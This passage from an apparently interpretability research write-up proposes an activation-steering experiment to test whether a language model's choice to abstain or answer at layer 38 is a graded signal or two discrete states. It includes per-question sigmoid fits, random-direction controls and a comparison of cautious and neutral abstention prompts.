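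*x*′ = *x* + (*t* − *w*·*x*) *w*.

Researchers could move *t* from the commit mean to the abstain mean in 40 steps of about 0.08 pooled standard deviations each, which avoids blending the content of two different questions. After each step, they would run the model on the rest of the prompt and record the log-odds of abstaining. A change at layer 38 can affect later tokens only through the layers above it, so they should repeat the test at earlier layers in case the model has already passed the signal to later tokens before layer 38.

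For question *i*, one could then compare a straight line with the curve

log-odds = *aᵢ* + *bᵢ* / (1 + *e*^(−κᵢ(*t* − *tᵢ*))),

where *tᵢ* is the location of the boundary and κᵢ its steepness. Each question needs its own curve because averaging can hide jumps. If every question switched abruptly, but the switching points were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average would take 2.56 standard deviations to rise from 10% to 90% of its range.

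Plotting the curves on the same axis as the held-out projections of unaltered questions would help to separate the rival accounts.

| Account | Response as one question's activation moves | Unaltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Graded signal with a later cut-off | log-odds rise steadily | no gap within one kind of question |
| Two states | log-odds stay flat, jump, then stay flat | few lie near the jump, even within one kind of question |
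| Two kinds of question | log-odds rise steadily or hardly change | two groups overall, but one within each kind |

A jump in the log-odds would not be enough to show that there are two states, because later layers could produce it by sharpening a graded signal. Supporting the two-state account requires both a jump and a shortage of questions whose unaltered activations lie near it. If the jump fell in the middle of the larger group, the gap in the histogram would have little to do with the decision.

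To test whether the jump is specific to the decision, researchers could move activations by the same amount along random directions, or along a direction that separates two topics on which the model always commits. They could also reach some of the same projections by rewording the questions or adding hints. If these natural activations gave very different log-odds from the artificial ones at the same *t*, the artificial ones would be a poor guide to ordinary behaviour.

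Researchers should run the experiment with both the cautious and the neutral abstention prompt, since Gemma 4 abstains much less often under the neutral one. If the prompt only moves a cut-off along a graded signal, the projection at which the model abstains half the time will be higher under the neutral prompt. If the activation has two states and the prompt changes how often the doubtful state leads to abstention, the jump should stay at the same projection, but the upper plateau should be lower under the neutral prompt.
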